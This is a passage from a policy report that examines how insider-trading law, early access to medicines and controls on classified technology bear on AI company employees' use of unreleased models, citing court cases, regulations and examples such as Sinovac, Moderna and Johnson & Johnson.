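A company that discovers such a product can choose whether to sue over it, but regulators and prosecutors can enforce insider-trading law whether or not the company wants them to. No American statute defines insider trading in general terms. Judges developed the offence from a broad ban on fraud, so its limits depend on who deceived whom. This approach works fairly well when an employee trades on secret information, but less well when the employee uses a secret tool.

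### How a ban on fraud came to cover insiders

The main American provision is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in connection with buying or selling a security. It also forbids misleading statements and fraudulent practices, but does not mention insiders or secret information. Someone can buy shares on secret information without saying anything false, so the courts had to decide when silence is fraudulent.

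The basic rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Chiarella worked for a printer that produced takeover documents. The bidders left the names blank until the final night, but he worked out which companies they planned to buy, bought shares in them, and made slightly more than $30,000 in fourteen months. The Court reversed his conviction because he had no relationship of trust with the people who sold him their shares. Silence is fraudulent only if the trader has a duty to speak, and that duty comes from such a relationship, not from merely knowing a secret. A company's insiders have this relationship with its shareholders, so they must either disclose what they know or refrain from trading.

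The U.S. Supreme Court considered when a person who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). Raymond Dirks, an investment analyst, heard from a former officer of Equity Funding that the company had vastly overstated its assets. While investigating, he told clients, some of whom sold their shares. The Court held that Dirks had done nothing illegal. The recipient of a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached it by tipping and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. Whether the insider breached the duty depends largely on whether they benefited personally. The SEC had long hoped to avoid having to prove motive, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*.

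Giving information to a friend who trades on it can count as a personal benefit to the giver. If an AI company employee gave a friend a model's test scores to trade on, both would therefore probably be liable. An employee who warned a journalist that an unreleased model is dangerous would probably not be liable, even if readers sold their shares.

*Chiarella* left open whether the printer had defrauded the companies whose documents he handled. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to bid for Pillsbury, a food company. He did no work on the bid, but bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. Although he owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, the Court held that a person commits fraud by secretly trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its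 source. This rule, known as the misappropriation theory, matters for AI staff because it applies whichever company's shares they trade.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on *Carpenter et al. v. United States* (1987), its earlier decision about a Wall Street Journal columnist who told stockbrokers what he was about to publish. The justices had split evenly on whether this was securities fraud, but upheld convictions for mail and wire fraud because a company's confidential information is its property. Wire fraud does not require a security, so prosecutors can also use it against people who place bets.

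The information must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court adopted a test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about secret merger talks. It weighs the probability of the event against its magnitude, which one can write as

expected effect = probability × magnitude

The Court set no threshold. If a merger would raise a share price by 40%, a 10% chance of the merger adds 4% to the share's expected value, and most investors would want to know about that chance.

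Four cases show how these rules apply to the staff of an AI company.

| What the employee does | Main American rule | Hardest point to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a model's launch date | Commodities rule 180.1 and wire fraud | Whether the law covers the contract |
| Sells a security company's shares before the announcement of a model that can hack | Rule 10b-5, misappropriation | Whether the duty to the employer covers that company's shares |
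| Sells the employer's shares after seeing a weak new model | Rule 10b-5, duty to shareholders | Whether an early result is material |
| Buys shares after an unreleased model analyses public filings | Uncertain | Whether the employee used any inside information |

### A bet on a launch date

A prediction-market contract is usually not a security, so prosecutors use the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's Rule 180.1. The commission adopted the rule in 2011, modelled it on Rule 10b-5, and said it would cover misappropriated information. The rule applies to futures, commodity sales and swaps. American law defines swaps broadly enough to include contracts that pay out on an event with a potential economic or commercial consequence.

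The launch of a frontier model easily fits that definition. The commercial consequence of one singer outranking another in Google's search data is less clear, which gives the defence in the Google case more to argue about. The engineer also lived in Switzerland, and Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* reports that lawyers at the firm Akin expect the case to help clarify how far American authorities can police foreign trading on these markets.

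The defence's other argument, that the search data had no commercial value to Google, has a recent precedent. In 2025 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, an employee of the digital-art marketplace OpenSea who had bought items shortly before the company featured them on its home page. The court held that information with no commercial value to the company is not property under the wire fraud law, and the jury might have convicted him of wire fraud over such information. A launch date is better protected because the developer has a business reason to keep it secret. A competitor who knew the date could release its own model a day earlier.

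An employee who bets on a model's launch date in breach of the company's rules has a weak defence. Prosecutors have already brought a case outside the corporate setting. Grantham-Philips notes that they charged a special forces soldier who made over $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the downfall of Venezuela's president, allegedly using classified information.

### Shares in a security company

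Suppose that in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an employee sold shares in a security software company because they expected news of the model's hacking abilities to hurt such companies.

*O'Hagan* covers the basic situation because the information came from Anthropic and the employee had a duty to Anthropic. It does not matter that she had no connection with the security company. If she put the chance of an announcement at 80% and the likely fall in the shares at 5%, the expected effect was 4%, which is probably material. But a hacking model might also increase demand for security software. If investors could reasonably disagree about whether the shares would rise or fall, her lawyers could argue that the information was not material.

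Her duty to Anthropic might not cover trades in that company's shares. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned in 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy his employer. Within minutes he bought options on shares in Incyte, another drug company, expecting their price to rise too. The SEC sued him for what lawyers call shadow trading, in the first case of its kind. A jury found him liable in 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, the judge ordered him to pay $321,197.40, three times his profit, but declined to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

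According to the law firm Proskauer, the SEC had three grounds for saying that Panuwat owed Medivation a duty not to make the trade. Medivation's trading policy covered other public companies, he had signed an agreement not to use its confidential information for personal benefit, and employees have a general legal duty to an employer who entrusts them with secrets. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* reports that, on materiality, the trial court reasoned that the two companies were connected as part of a niche of the drug market.

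Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes the hearing on June 11. Medivation's policy banned trading in "another publicly traded company", followed by a list that included partners, customers and competitors. Judge Lawrence VanDyke thought the policy clearly favoured Panuwat, who argued that the list was complete and that Incyte wasn't on it. VanDyke also asked whether a written policy should override the general duty to an employer. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sceptical of the defence. Akin thought even VanDyke's comments pointed to a new trial at most.

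If VanDyke's reading is right, the wording of a company's policy could decide the security-share case. OpenAI's ban on using its secrets for personal gain would cover the sale regardless of the security company's relationship with OpenAI. A policy that listed only partners, customers, suppliers and competitors might not cover it, unless the AI company had given the security company early access as a partner.

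European law mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't require proof that the trader deceived an employer. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines inside information as precise, non-public information that relates directly or indirectly to an issuer or a financial instrument and would be likely to affect prices significantly if made public. It bans trading by anyone who has such information through their work, and by others who know or ought to know that it is inside information. If the security company's shares traded on an EU market, a regulator there would mainly have to prove that the employee's knowledge was precise enough and likely to affect the price.

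### The employer's own shares

Selling the employer's shares after seeing a weak new model is the most traditional of the four cases. The employee sells to people who are about to become shareholders, and *Chiarella* requires insiders to disclose or abstain. Junior staff and engineers are not exempt. Law360's *Ex-Finance Pro At The Trade Desk Cops To Insider Trading* reports that a financial planner admitted in November 2026 to trading on the advertising company's confidential earnings, which prosecutors said made him over $338,000. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former engineer at the security company Palo Alto Networks, though he avoided prison, according to Law360's *Ex-Palo Alto Insider Trader Avoids Prison After 9th Circ. Trip*.

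In *O'Hagan*, the Court explained that the duty also covers consultants and other outsiders whom a company temporarily trusts with confidential information. External testers who see an unreleased model could easily fall into this group.

Materiality is harder to judge for a model than for quarterly earnings. A disappointing snapshot may improve with more training, and one poor benchmark score may be noise. Suppose the weakness has a 30% chance of lasting until release, and a weak release would cut the share price by 20%. The expected drop is 6%, or about $90 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. If an employee noticed only that the model wrote worse poetry than its predecessor, that information would probably not be material.

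Anthropic's employees now face the question of whether insider-trading law applies whenever they want to sell shares. The company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, under the ticker ANT. The company was valued at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026) and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50, up 34% (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026).

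Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the law behind Rule 10b-5, covers securities whether or not they trade on an exchange, so an employee who sold private shares while hiding a failed model could have committed fraud even before Anthropic's listing. But private sales are occasional, and the company often arranges them, whereas on Nasdaq an employee can sell to a stranger within seconds. Revell (2026) noted in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors, so many of those strangers may be ordinary savers.

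The listing also let employees of other companies trade Anthropic's shares. An OpenAI researcher who has used a much stronger unreleased model could bet against those shares before OpenAI announces the model. This resembles Panuwat's trade but is easier to prosecute, because OpenAI and Anthropic are plainly competitors. Anthropic's own staff could trade shares in its investors. Dina reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 14%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by roughly $22 billion. Whether that is material to Amazon's shareholders depends on Amazon's size, and an employee who sold Amazon shares would face less legal risk than one who sold Anthropic's.

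A secret about a model may also last a long time. American law does not generally require a listed company to announce every material development at once. The company must file regular reports and avoid misleading investors, but it can often stay silent about a weak model snapshot between reports. The EU regulation instead requires issuers to publish inside information that directly concerns them as soon as possible, with some exceptions for delay. Employees have to refrain from selling for as long as the company stays silent.

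If an employee does sell, the SEC does not have to find a buyer who lost money before it can recover the profit. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this on June 4, 2026, according to Foley's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026). This helps the SEC when the sale is on an exchange, where it may be hard to tell who bought the employee's shares.

### An unreleased model and public filings

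In the remaining case, an employee buys shares in a shipping company after an unreleased model has valued it from its published accounts. She knows no secrets about the company, and she isn't trading on knowledge of the model's launch or abilities.

American law normally protects investment research. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented in *Chiarella* because he wanted a broader ban on insider trading, but he still defended investors who profit from experience, careful analysis and foresight. He would have withdrawn that protection only from traders who got their advantage by "some unlawful means". A bank that pays for a thousand runs of the best public model before buying shares is doing ordinary research on a large budget. An AI company employee who uses an unreleased model is doing similar research, but with a better tool that belongs to the company.

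If an employee trades on an answer from an unreleased model, a prosecutor could argue either that she took the answer from her employer or that she took the use of the model. The law treats these two acts differently.

If she took an answer, the prosecutor has to show that the answer was her employer's confidential information. *Carpenter* helps the prosecutor. The newspaper columns in that case were a journalist's analysis and contained no inside information from the companies they discussed, but the newspaper still owned them and had the right to keep them secret until publication. An analysis of public facts can therefore be confidential property.

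But the columnist traded on more than his opinion, because he knew that the newspaper was about to publish the column and that publication could move the price. Nobody is going to publish the model's answer about the shipping company, so the employee profits only if the answer is right. The newspaper had also employed the columnist to write the column, whereas the developer never asked for the valuation. The case would be much closer to *Carpenter* if the developer had tested the model by having it value 500 companies and planned to publish the results, and an employee had traded on them before publication.

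The model's answer would also have to be material, which depends on how good the model is. Suppose each share the model recommends will either rise or fall by 20%, and the model is right 55% of the time. The expected gain is 0.55 × 20 − 0.45 × 20, or 2%. Many investors would treat that as one opinion among many. If the model is right 90% of the time, the expected gain is 16%, and any reasonable investor would want to see its answer. As models improve, the answer to the same question about the same accounts could therefore go from opinion to material information within a few years. But 90% accuracy is very hard to reach in real markets, because other investors are also using good models.

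According to the EU regulation's introduction, research and estimates based on public data are not inside information in themselves, but the views of a recognised commentator may be, if publishing them would affect prices. A developer that regularly published its model's forecasts might come within this exception, but an employee's private question to the model probably would not.

The employee may also be wrong that she used only public information. Unreleased models can have access to a developer's internal channels, as Mythos Preview did. If the shipping company is a customer and a colleague has mentioned on Slack that it is about to cancel a large order of ships, the model might use that message in its estimate. The employee would then have traded partly on inside information without knowing it. Her ignorance would be a good defence to a criminal charge, because under *O'Hagan* prosecutors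 must prove a willful violation. To ensure that the estimate used only public filings, she would have to cut the model off from everything else in the company.

If an employee misappropriated the use of an unreleased model, the main obstacle to applying insider-trading law is a distinction that the government itself proposed in *O'Hagan*. Someone who embezzles cash and buys shares with it has committed a crime, but not securities fraud, because the fraud is complete once the thief has the money, which could buy many other things. A secret takeover plan is different because its value ordinarily comes from trading on it.

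On this distinction, a frontier model is closer to cash. It can write software, check a proof or plan a holiday, and the employee has misused it as soon as she runs a private request, even if she never buys a share. A prosecutor could reply that the deception continues until she trades on the answer, but this depends on the claim that the answer was confidential information and so faces the same difficulties. The better reading of current American law is that her purchase is not insider trading, although a court might disagree if the company's rules expressly made all output confidential and banned trading on it.

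If an AI company allows staff to use unreleased models for their own investments, the federal misappropriation theory does not apply to those trades. Under *O'Hagan*, a person who tells the source of the information that she plans to trade has not deceived it. The company's permission does not make the people who sell to its staff any better off.

Other criminal laws fit only slightly better. Prosecutors can charge theft of trade secrets when someone takes a trading tool. Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial* describes the trial of a man accused of stealing code worth a billion dollars from his former employer, which he denies. The employee with the shipping shares has taken neither code nor the model. The federal computer-crime law probably does not cover the employee either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer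 did not exceed his authorised access by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though he did it for a bribe.

### What the employer could recover

Agency law covers more of this conduct. It is mostly state law and governs people who act on behalf of others, including employees. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary, has one rule against using an employer's confidential information for one's own purposes and another against using its property that way. The second rule applies to the shipping purchase whether or not the answer was secret. It also applies to an employee who uses the model to collect a bug bounty or win a contest, neither of which involves trading securities.

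An employer may be able to claim an employee's profit even if it lost nothing. In the English case *Reading v Attorney-General* (1951), a British army sergeant in Egypt had earned about £20,000 by riding in uniform on lorries carrying illegal goods, so that the police would let them through. The House of Lords held that the Crown could keep the money. The sergeant had sold no military secret, but he could earn the money only because of his uniform. An employee with access to an unreleased model has a similar advantage from her position.

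The amount an American employer would recover is less clear. If the employee made $50,000 on the shares, a court could award either the profit or the value of the computing time she used, which might be a dollar or two. The earlier *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) allowed the employer to claim the profit if its property was the predominant cause of that profit. She would reply that she chose the company, risked her own savings and could have got a similar answer from a public model. The last point would be easy to test roughly by giving the public model the same accounts.

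Agency law is also weaker in practice, because only the employer can enforce it. A company may not want a public lawsuit with a valued researcher over her share account, and it can give her permission to trade. Under criminal law, an employer cannot forgive a fraud on the market in the same way once it has happened.

### Whom the ban protects

Whether the law should go further depends on why it bans insider trading. One reason is fairness to other traders. The appeals court in *Chiarella* thought everyone should have equal access to important information, but the Supreme Court rejected this as the basis of Rule 10b-5. Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent proposed a narrower version, under which people could not exploit a "structural informational advantage" from confidential information that others could not legally get.

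Blackmun's idea would extend naturally to unreleased models, because an outsider can work harder or buy more computing power but cannot buy the model. The unfairness is smaller than with secret information, though. The Google engineer allegedly knew the results he was betting on, while a model gives the employee only a better estimate, which competitors can match once a similar model is on sale. The unfairness would grow if developers permanently kept their best models for themselves.

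Anybody who objects to the employee's purchase because it is unfair to the seller should object at least as strongly if Anthropic uses an unreleased model to make the same purchase on its own account. The company could trade far more than any member of staff. But it would deceive no employer, and current law generally allows people to trade on information they have produced themselves. For example, *Chiarella* notes that a company planning a takeover could buy up to 5% of its target before disclosing the plan.

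A second reason is to protect the employer's property, which is closer to the reasoning in *O'Hagan*. This reason applies fully to a capability, because the developer owns the model just as it owns its secrets. But on this reasoning, other traders have no protection when the owner consents, and the company's own trading is harmless.

The third reason is market confidence. The Court argued in *O'Hagan* that investors would hesitate to put money into a market where others could freely trade on stolen information, because research and skill cannot overcome that disadvantage. The argument is weaker when the advantage is a capability rather than information. Investors already trade against firms with better computers and analysts, and a few thousand more people with a temporary edge would probably not drive them away. But investors might leave if a developer traded billions of dollars with a model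 that nobody else could use.

Henry Manne, an American law professor, argued in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) that banning insider trading does more harm than good. When insiders buy on good news, the price rises towards its correct level before the announcement, so other investors trade at more accurate prices. Manne also thought that trading profits were a good way to reward innovation, since a company cannot set pay in advance for an invention nobody has thought of yet. Most long-term investors would lose little, because they would have bought or sold anyway.

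Critics reply that insiders can profit just as easily from bad news, which rewards failure, and that anyone who hears a secret can earn as much from it as the inventor. Insiders may also delay an announcement until they have finished trading. Dealers who fear trading against insiders protect themselves by charging everyone more to trade. Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk, in *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), found that companies' cost of raising money from shareholders did not change when a country banned insider trading, but fell after the first prosecution. Other reforms made at the same time could explain the fall, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that insider trading is harmless.

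Manne's argument about prices is stronger when employees trade on an unreleased model's analysis than when they trade on secret information. An employee who discovers from public accounts that a shipping company is undervalued has done useful research, and her purchase moves the price closer to the company's value. If the ban stopped her, the error would last until somebody else found it. His argument about rewards is much weaker here, because most of Anthropic's employees can use its unreleased models, including people who did nothing to build them, and the company can already reward its best researchers with shares.

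The critics' point about delay also applies to unreleased models. Just as an insider with secret news gains from postponing the announcement, an employee who profits from an unreleased model gains from postponing its release. A single engineer has little influence over the release date, but the staff who decide whether a model is safe enough to sell would have a personal reason to keep it internal. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether those staff were acting out of caution or self-interest.

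## How is early access to medicines controlled?

Drug companies also hold back products that outsiders want, but regulators, ethics boards and doctors share the decision about who may use them early. These groups leave records that others can check.

### The normal route

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs a regulator's permission for a Phase 1 trial, in which a few people take the drug, mainly to see whether it is safe. Phase 2 uses a larger group to find a suitable dose and look for early signs of benefit. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in an even larger group. McGregor (2020), in *A Chinese vaccine maker is injecting employees and their families*, explains that Phase 3 trials of COVID-19 vaccines included tens of thousands of volunteers, to test whether the vaccines worked and find rare side effects.

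Participants in a drug trial must know the risks and agree freely. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must also approve the study. Global News' *China company boasts employees helped ‘pre-test’ potential coronavirus vaccine* says most American research institutions make no exception for scientists who experiment on themselves. Doctors who run a trial report harms to the company, which must report those that are serious and unexpected to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). More people take the drug only as the evidence for it improves.

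### Expanded access

Some patients will die before a drug's trial ends, or are too ill to join it. The FDA may let them have the drug through expanded access, also known as compassionate use. FDA's *Expanded Access* sets out the main conditions. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening illness, no comparable treatment and no way to join a trial, and the possible benefit must justify the risk. Supplying the drug must not interfere with its development.

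The patient's doctor first asks the company for the drug. If the company agrees, the doctor applies to a review board and to the FDA, and treatment can normally start after 30 days, or sooner if the FDA allows it. Poddar's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* describes a faster procedure for emergencies. The FDA can give permission by telephone and treatment can begin at once, but the doctor must notify the board within five working days and send the FDA a written application within fifteen. When treatment ends, the doctor reports the results, including any harm.

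The FDA rarely refuses requests for expanded access. In the 2023 fiscal year, it allowed 2,362 of the 2,398 requests it received for drugs and biological products, or 98.5%, according to its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. *Expanded Access* (2026), by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the agency, gives a typical approval rate of about 99%.

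These figures overstate a patient's chances because they leave out requests companies have already turned down. The FDA cannot make a company supply a drug. It can only require the company to publish its policy, including how to apply and the general criteria for a decision. The FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026) says the policy must be public by the start of the first Phase 2 or Phase 3 study, or earlier for some promising drugs.

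### The Right to Try Act

In May 2018 a new US law added a second route, which bypasses the FDA's review of individual requests. The table's information on that law comes from the FDA's *Right to Try*.

| | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's illness | Serious or immediately life-threatening | Life-threatening |
| Evidence about the drug | Possible benefit must justify the risk | Phase 1 complete and development continuing |
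| FDA permission | Required | Not required |
| Ethics review | Before treatment, or soon after it starts in an emergency | Not required |
| Consent | Required | Required in writing |
| Reports | Harms during treatment, and results at the end | Yearly totals of doses, patients and serious harms |
| Company's duty to supply | None | None |

Few companies have used the new route. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 drugs from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. One drug may have gone to many patients, so these counts are not directly comparable with the thousands of expanded-access requests. They still suggest that the FDA was not the main obstacle. The Cato Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* makes a similar point about a patient named in the law who has ALS, a fatal nerve disease. In 2019 he still could not get treatment because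 companies declined to provide it.

### When company staff went first

Employees of vaccine makers have sometimes received a product before the public. Sinopharm, a Chinese state-owned company, said that 30 "special volunteers", including top executives, took its experimental COVID-19 vaccine at the end of March 2020. The government did not approve Phase 1 trials of the company's two candidates until mid to late April. The Associated Press noted that Sinopharm publicised the "pre-test" with photographs of seven volunteers, identified by name and title.

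By June, China was offering two vaccines from a Sinopharm subsidiary to employees of large state-run companies who planned to travel abroad for work, according to Fortune's *China offers shots of experimental coronavirus vaccines to employees of state-run companies* (2020). In July the government began an emergency programme for groups such as medical workers, though it did not confirm this until August 25.

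Sinovac, another Chinese vaccine maker, used the programme for its own staff. On September 6 its chief executive, Yin Weidong, said about 90% of employees and their families had taken its vaccine, which was still in Phase 3 trials. Dawn's *90pc of China’s Sinovac employees, families took virus vaccine* (2020), a Reuters report, says the company had offered it to roughly 2,000 to 3,000 employees and their families. Yin, his wife and his parents took it. He said participation was voluntary, that people had learned of the possible side effects beforehand, and that an outbreak among staff could have interrupted production.

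Critics doubted that employees could choose freely. Yanzhong Huang, a global health expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Associated Press that staff might feel pressure to take part when their executives had done so. Derrick Au, a bioethicist in Hong Kong, said employees may not be the best volunteers because their relationship with the company is unequal. A 90% acceptance rate could reflect either confidence in the vaccine or pressure from managers.

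Vaccinating staff also provides little evidence about rare harms. If a side effect affects a share r of people, the chance of seeing at least one case among n people is

chance = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 0.3% with Sinopharm's 30 volunteers, about 26% with 3,000 people, and 86% with 20,000 vaccinated people in a large trial. A trial also has a comparison group. Without one, doctors could not easily tell whether the vaccine had caused a particular case. Yin himself said that regulators would not rely mainly on data from the emergency programme.

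Moderna, an American company, waited for more evidence, offering its vaccine to staff after the FDA had authorised it for emergency use. On December 29, 2020, it extended the offer to workers, contractors and board members in the United States, and to adults in their households (Moderna, 2020). The company said participation was voluntary and confidential, the doses were separate from those it owed the government, and it had notified health authorities in advance. Like Sinovac, it wanted to avoid disruption to its work.

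The complaint about Moderna's plan to offer its COVID-19 vaccine to employees was about fairness. Citeline's *Moderna Implements More Expansive Employee COVID-19 Vaccination Program Than Pfizer* noted that the plan could draw criticism while some priority groups were still waiting. Pfizer, which also had an authorised vaccine, planned to wait until its employees became eligible under national guidelines. Business Insider put Moderna's workforce at nearly 1,200, so two doses each would take about 2,400 doses. CBS News' *Moderna Makes Coronavirus Vaccine Available To Its Employees* reported that Massachusetts expected roughly 120,000 initial doses, which makes Moderna's share equivalent to about 2% of that supply. The plan required few doses, but it let board members get the vaccine before some people at much higher risk.

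Sinopharm's volunteers took a vaccine that nobody had tested in people, so going first was a burden. Moderna's staff were privileged to go first, because their vaccine was scarce and Phase 3 trials had already shown that it worked.

### An outside committee

Companies also have to choose among patients who request a drug. In 2016 the journalist Asher Mullard wrote that companies typically decided case by case, and that social media campaigns and personal connections could sway them. One such campaign concerned Josh Hardy, a boy whose doctor had asked a company for an unapproved drug.

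In 2015 Johnson & Johnson asked medical ethicists at New York University (NYU) for a fairer way to handle requests for early access. It expected many requests for daratumumab, a promising drug for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, and at first had little to spare outside its trials. The ethicists set up the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee, whose ten members included doctors, ethicists and patient representatives from five countries. NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* lists Arthur Caplan as chair and Alison Bateman-House as deputy, both unpaid and without a vote.

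The company's doctors screened each request first. They turned away patients who could join a trial, who still had approved treatments to try, or for whom the drug seemed too risky. The committee then reviewed the remaining requests, with the patient's name, sex and country removed. Each week a doctor, an ethicist and a patient advocate from the committee voted. Company staff could answer medical questions but could not attend the vote. The committee promised a recommendation within five working days, or within 24 hours in an emergency.

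Committee members had agreed on their criteria in advance. They asked whether the drug was likely to harm the patient, whether there was evidence that it might help, and whether the patient was well enough to benefit for a reasonable time. If supply ran short and two patients were otherwise equal, the committee could favour someone who was much younger, had sole responsibility for dependants or had previously taken part in a trial. It ignored income, occupation and marital status. Members rejected a lottery because it would ignore medical differences, and they rejected a first-come, first-served system because it would favour patients with well-informed doctors.

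During the 19-month pilot, Johnson & Johnson considered 324 requests. It reports that its screening excluded 144, the committee recommended 163 of the rest, and the company approved 165. The two extra patients had supplied more medical information after the committee first turned them down. About half of the requests succeeded, far below the FDA's 98.5% approval rate. The comparison is loose because most requests came from Europe and many of the excluded patients had other options, but it shows how much can depend on the company's decision.

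The pilot also shows the limits of the committee's independence. The company paid for it, screened out eight times as many requests as the committee initially declined, and kept the right to make the final decision. Some academics feared that the ethicists would appear to endorse a commercial product. But the company followed every positive recommendation, and an outside firm concluded that the process had been fair.

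The committee found a source of unfairness it could not correct. Most requests came from a small number of doctors, so a patient's chances depended partly on having a doctor who knew about the programme and could complete its English-language form. *Cost of Compassionate Use is Simply Too High*, in Bioethics Today, calls the committee a noble attempt but raises the more basic concern that desperate patients may not understand the risks of an unproven drug, however fairly a company distributes it.

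Johnson & Johnson has since taken back most individual decisions. MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan write in *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years* that the company now reviews requests itself and consults the committee only on unusual ones. The committee also advises on the criteria for each new drug. All three writers have worked on the project, so their favourable view of it is not independent.

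### Patients and AI staff compared

Consent is a strong safeguard when a patient tries an unproven drug, because the patient bears most of the risk. An employee's consent to using an unreleased model does nothing to protect strangers. The employee gets faster work, a publication or perhaps a trading profit, while a fault in the model may damage a stranger's computer.

Early access to medicines can also harm other people, though less directly. If anyone could get an unproven drug, fewer patients would join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and future patients would lack the evidence from that trial. In August 2020 Anthony Fauci, then a senior American health official, warned that releasing one vaccine too early could make it difficult for trials of other vaccines to recruit volunteers. The FDA's rule against interfering with a drug's development is a closer precedent for AI than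 consent is, because it protects future patients who have not agreed to anything.

Patients also have a stronger claim to early access. Expanded access is for people with no comparable alternative, who may die if they are refused. An AI employee without the newest internal model works somewhat more slowly, but can still use a public model that is, on average, about two months behind. The AI companies' position is closer to the vaccine makers' argument about keeping production going. That argument is fairly persuasive when staff use a model to find faults before release, since the public also benefits, but less so when they use it to get ahead of competitors.

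Medicines also get used up, while models do not. A dose of daratumumab given to one patient cannot go to another, and because the dose depends on weight, one heavy patient might need as much as two small ones. Computing time for a model can run short on a given day, but a company can buy more. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, not because it lacked computers. Ranking applicants by need would not solve that problem, so the company had to decide whom it could trust.

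Recorded criteria apply well to AI because they depend on neither illness nor scarcity. If a company writes down who may use a product early and why, others can check whether it made exceptions for friends or executives. Independent allocation applies in part. Personal connections could also sway an AI developer's choice of outside partners, and the committee showed that outsiders can judge requests within days. But the committee chose only among patients and never decided what Johnson & Johnson's own staff could use, so it is a weaker precedent for controlling internal access.

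Mandatory reporting of harm is the most widely used control, since even the Right to Try Act requires it. It would be harder for AI. A doctor knows which patient took a drug, but someone whose computer an unreleased model has damaged may not know that a model was involved, so the developer would have to look for harm itself. Reports of harm also leave out the benefits. The daratumumab committee repeatedly asked how its patients had fared, but the company could tell it only how many resupply requests had come in, a rough guide to how many patients were still alive.

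## How is access to classified technology controlled?

Classified technology is a closer parallel to internal deployment than medicine is, because a drug company has little use of its own for an unapproved drug. Intelligence agencies and armed forces keep technology secret so that they can use it, and their staff may work for years with a capability that nobody outside can buy. Governments also have long experience with employees who misuse such access.

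### What each control is for

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the main American rules. It lets officials classify information if they can identify how its disclosure might damage national security. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know.

A security clearance is an agency's judgement that a person is trustworthy. It is meant to keep out spies and people whom a foreign government could bribe or blackmail. Because the check comes before access, it is weak against someone who becomes jealous or falls into debt years later.

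A person has a need-to-know only if they require the specific information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A cleared analyst who works on one country has no right to browse files on another. The rule limits how much a single spy can take. It also forbids access out of curiosity or for private use, since neither is an authorised function.

Compartments, which the order calls special access programs, restrict a secret to people on a list. Officials may create one only if the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules would not protect it. They must keep the list reasonably small and review each compartment every year. A compartment mainly limits the damage from one leak or one traitor.

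According to ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), standards from 2012 require agencies to monitor and audit what users do on classified networks once they have access. The memorandum that introduced the standards, the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012), lists espionage, violence and unauthorised disclosure as threats. It does not list private use that leaks nothing, although the same audit logs can reveal it.

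Outside bodies watch for misuse by the agency itself, which managers have little reason to report. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and an office in the National Archives can inspect agencies for compliance. Courts and Congress also have oversight powers. For example, a federal court must approve surveillance each year under Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

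### Twelve cases at the NSA

The NSA intercepts foreign communications. In August 2013, Senator Charles Grassley asked its inspector general how often staff had deliberately misused that power. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with a letter describing 12 confirmed cases since January 2003. The office had two more investigations open and was reviewing another allegation.

| Employee | Misuse | How it came to light | Outcome |
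|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian abroad | Looked up his girlfriend's phone records, 2004 | He reported it before a polygraph (lie-detector) test, 2011 | Prosecutors declined the case; he retired before any discipline |
| Civilian abroad | Targeted his girlfriend's phone for about a month, 2003 | He admitted it during a polygraph and interview, 2005 | Retired before the investigation ended |
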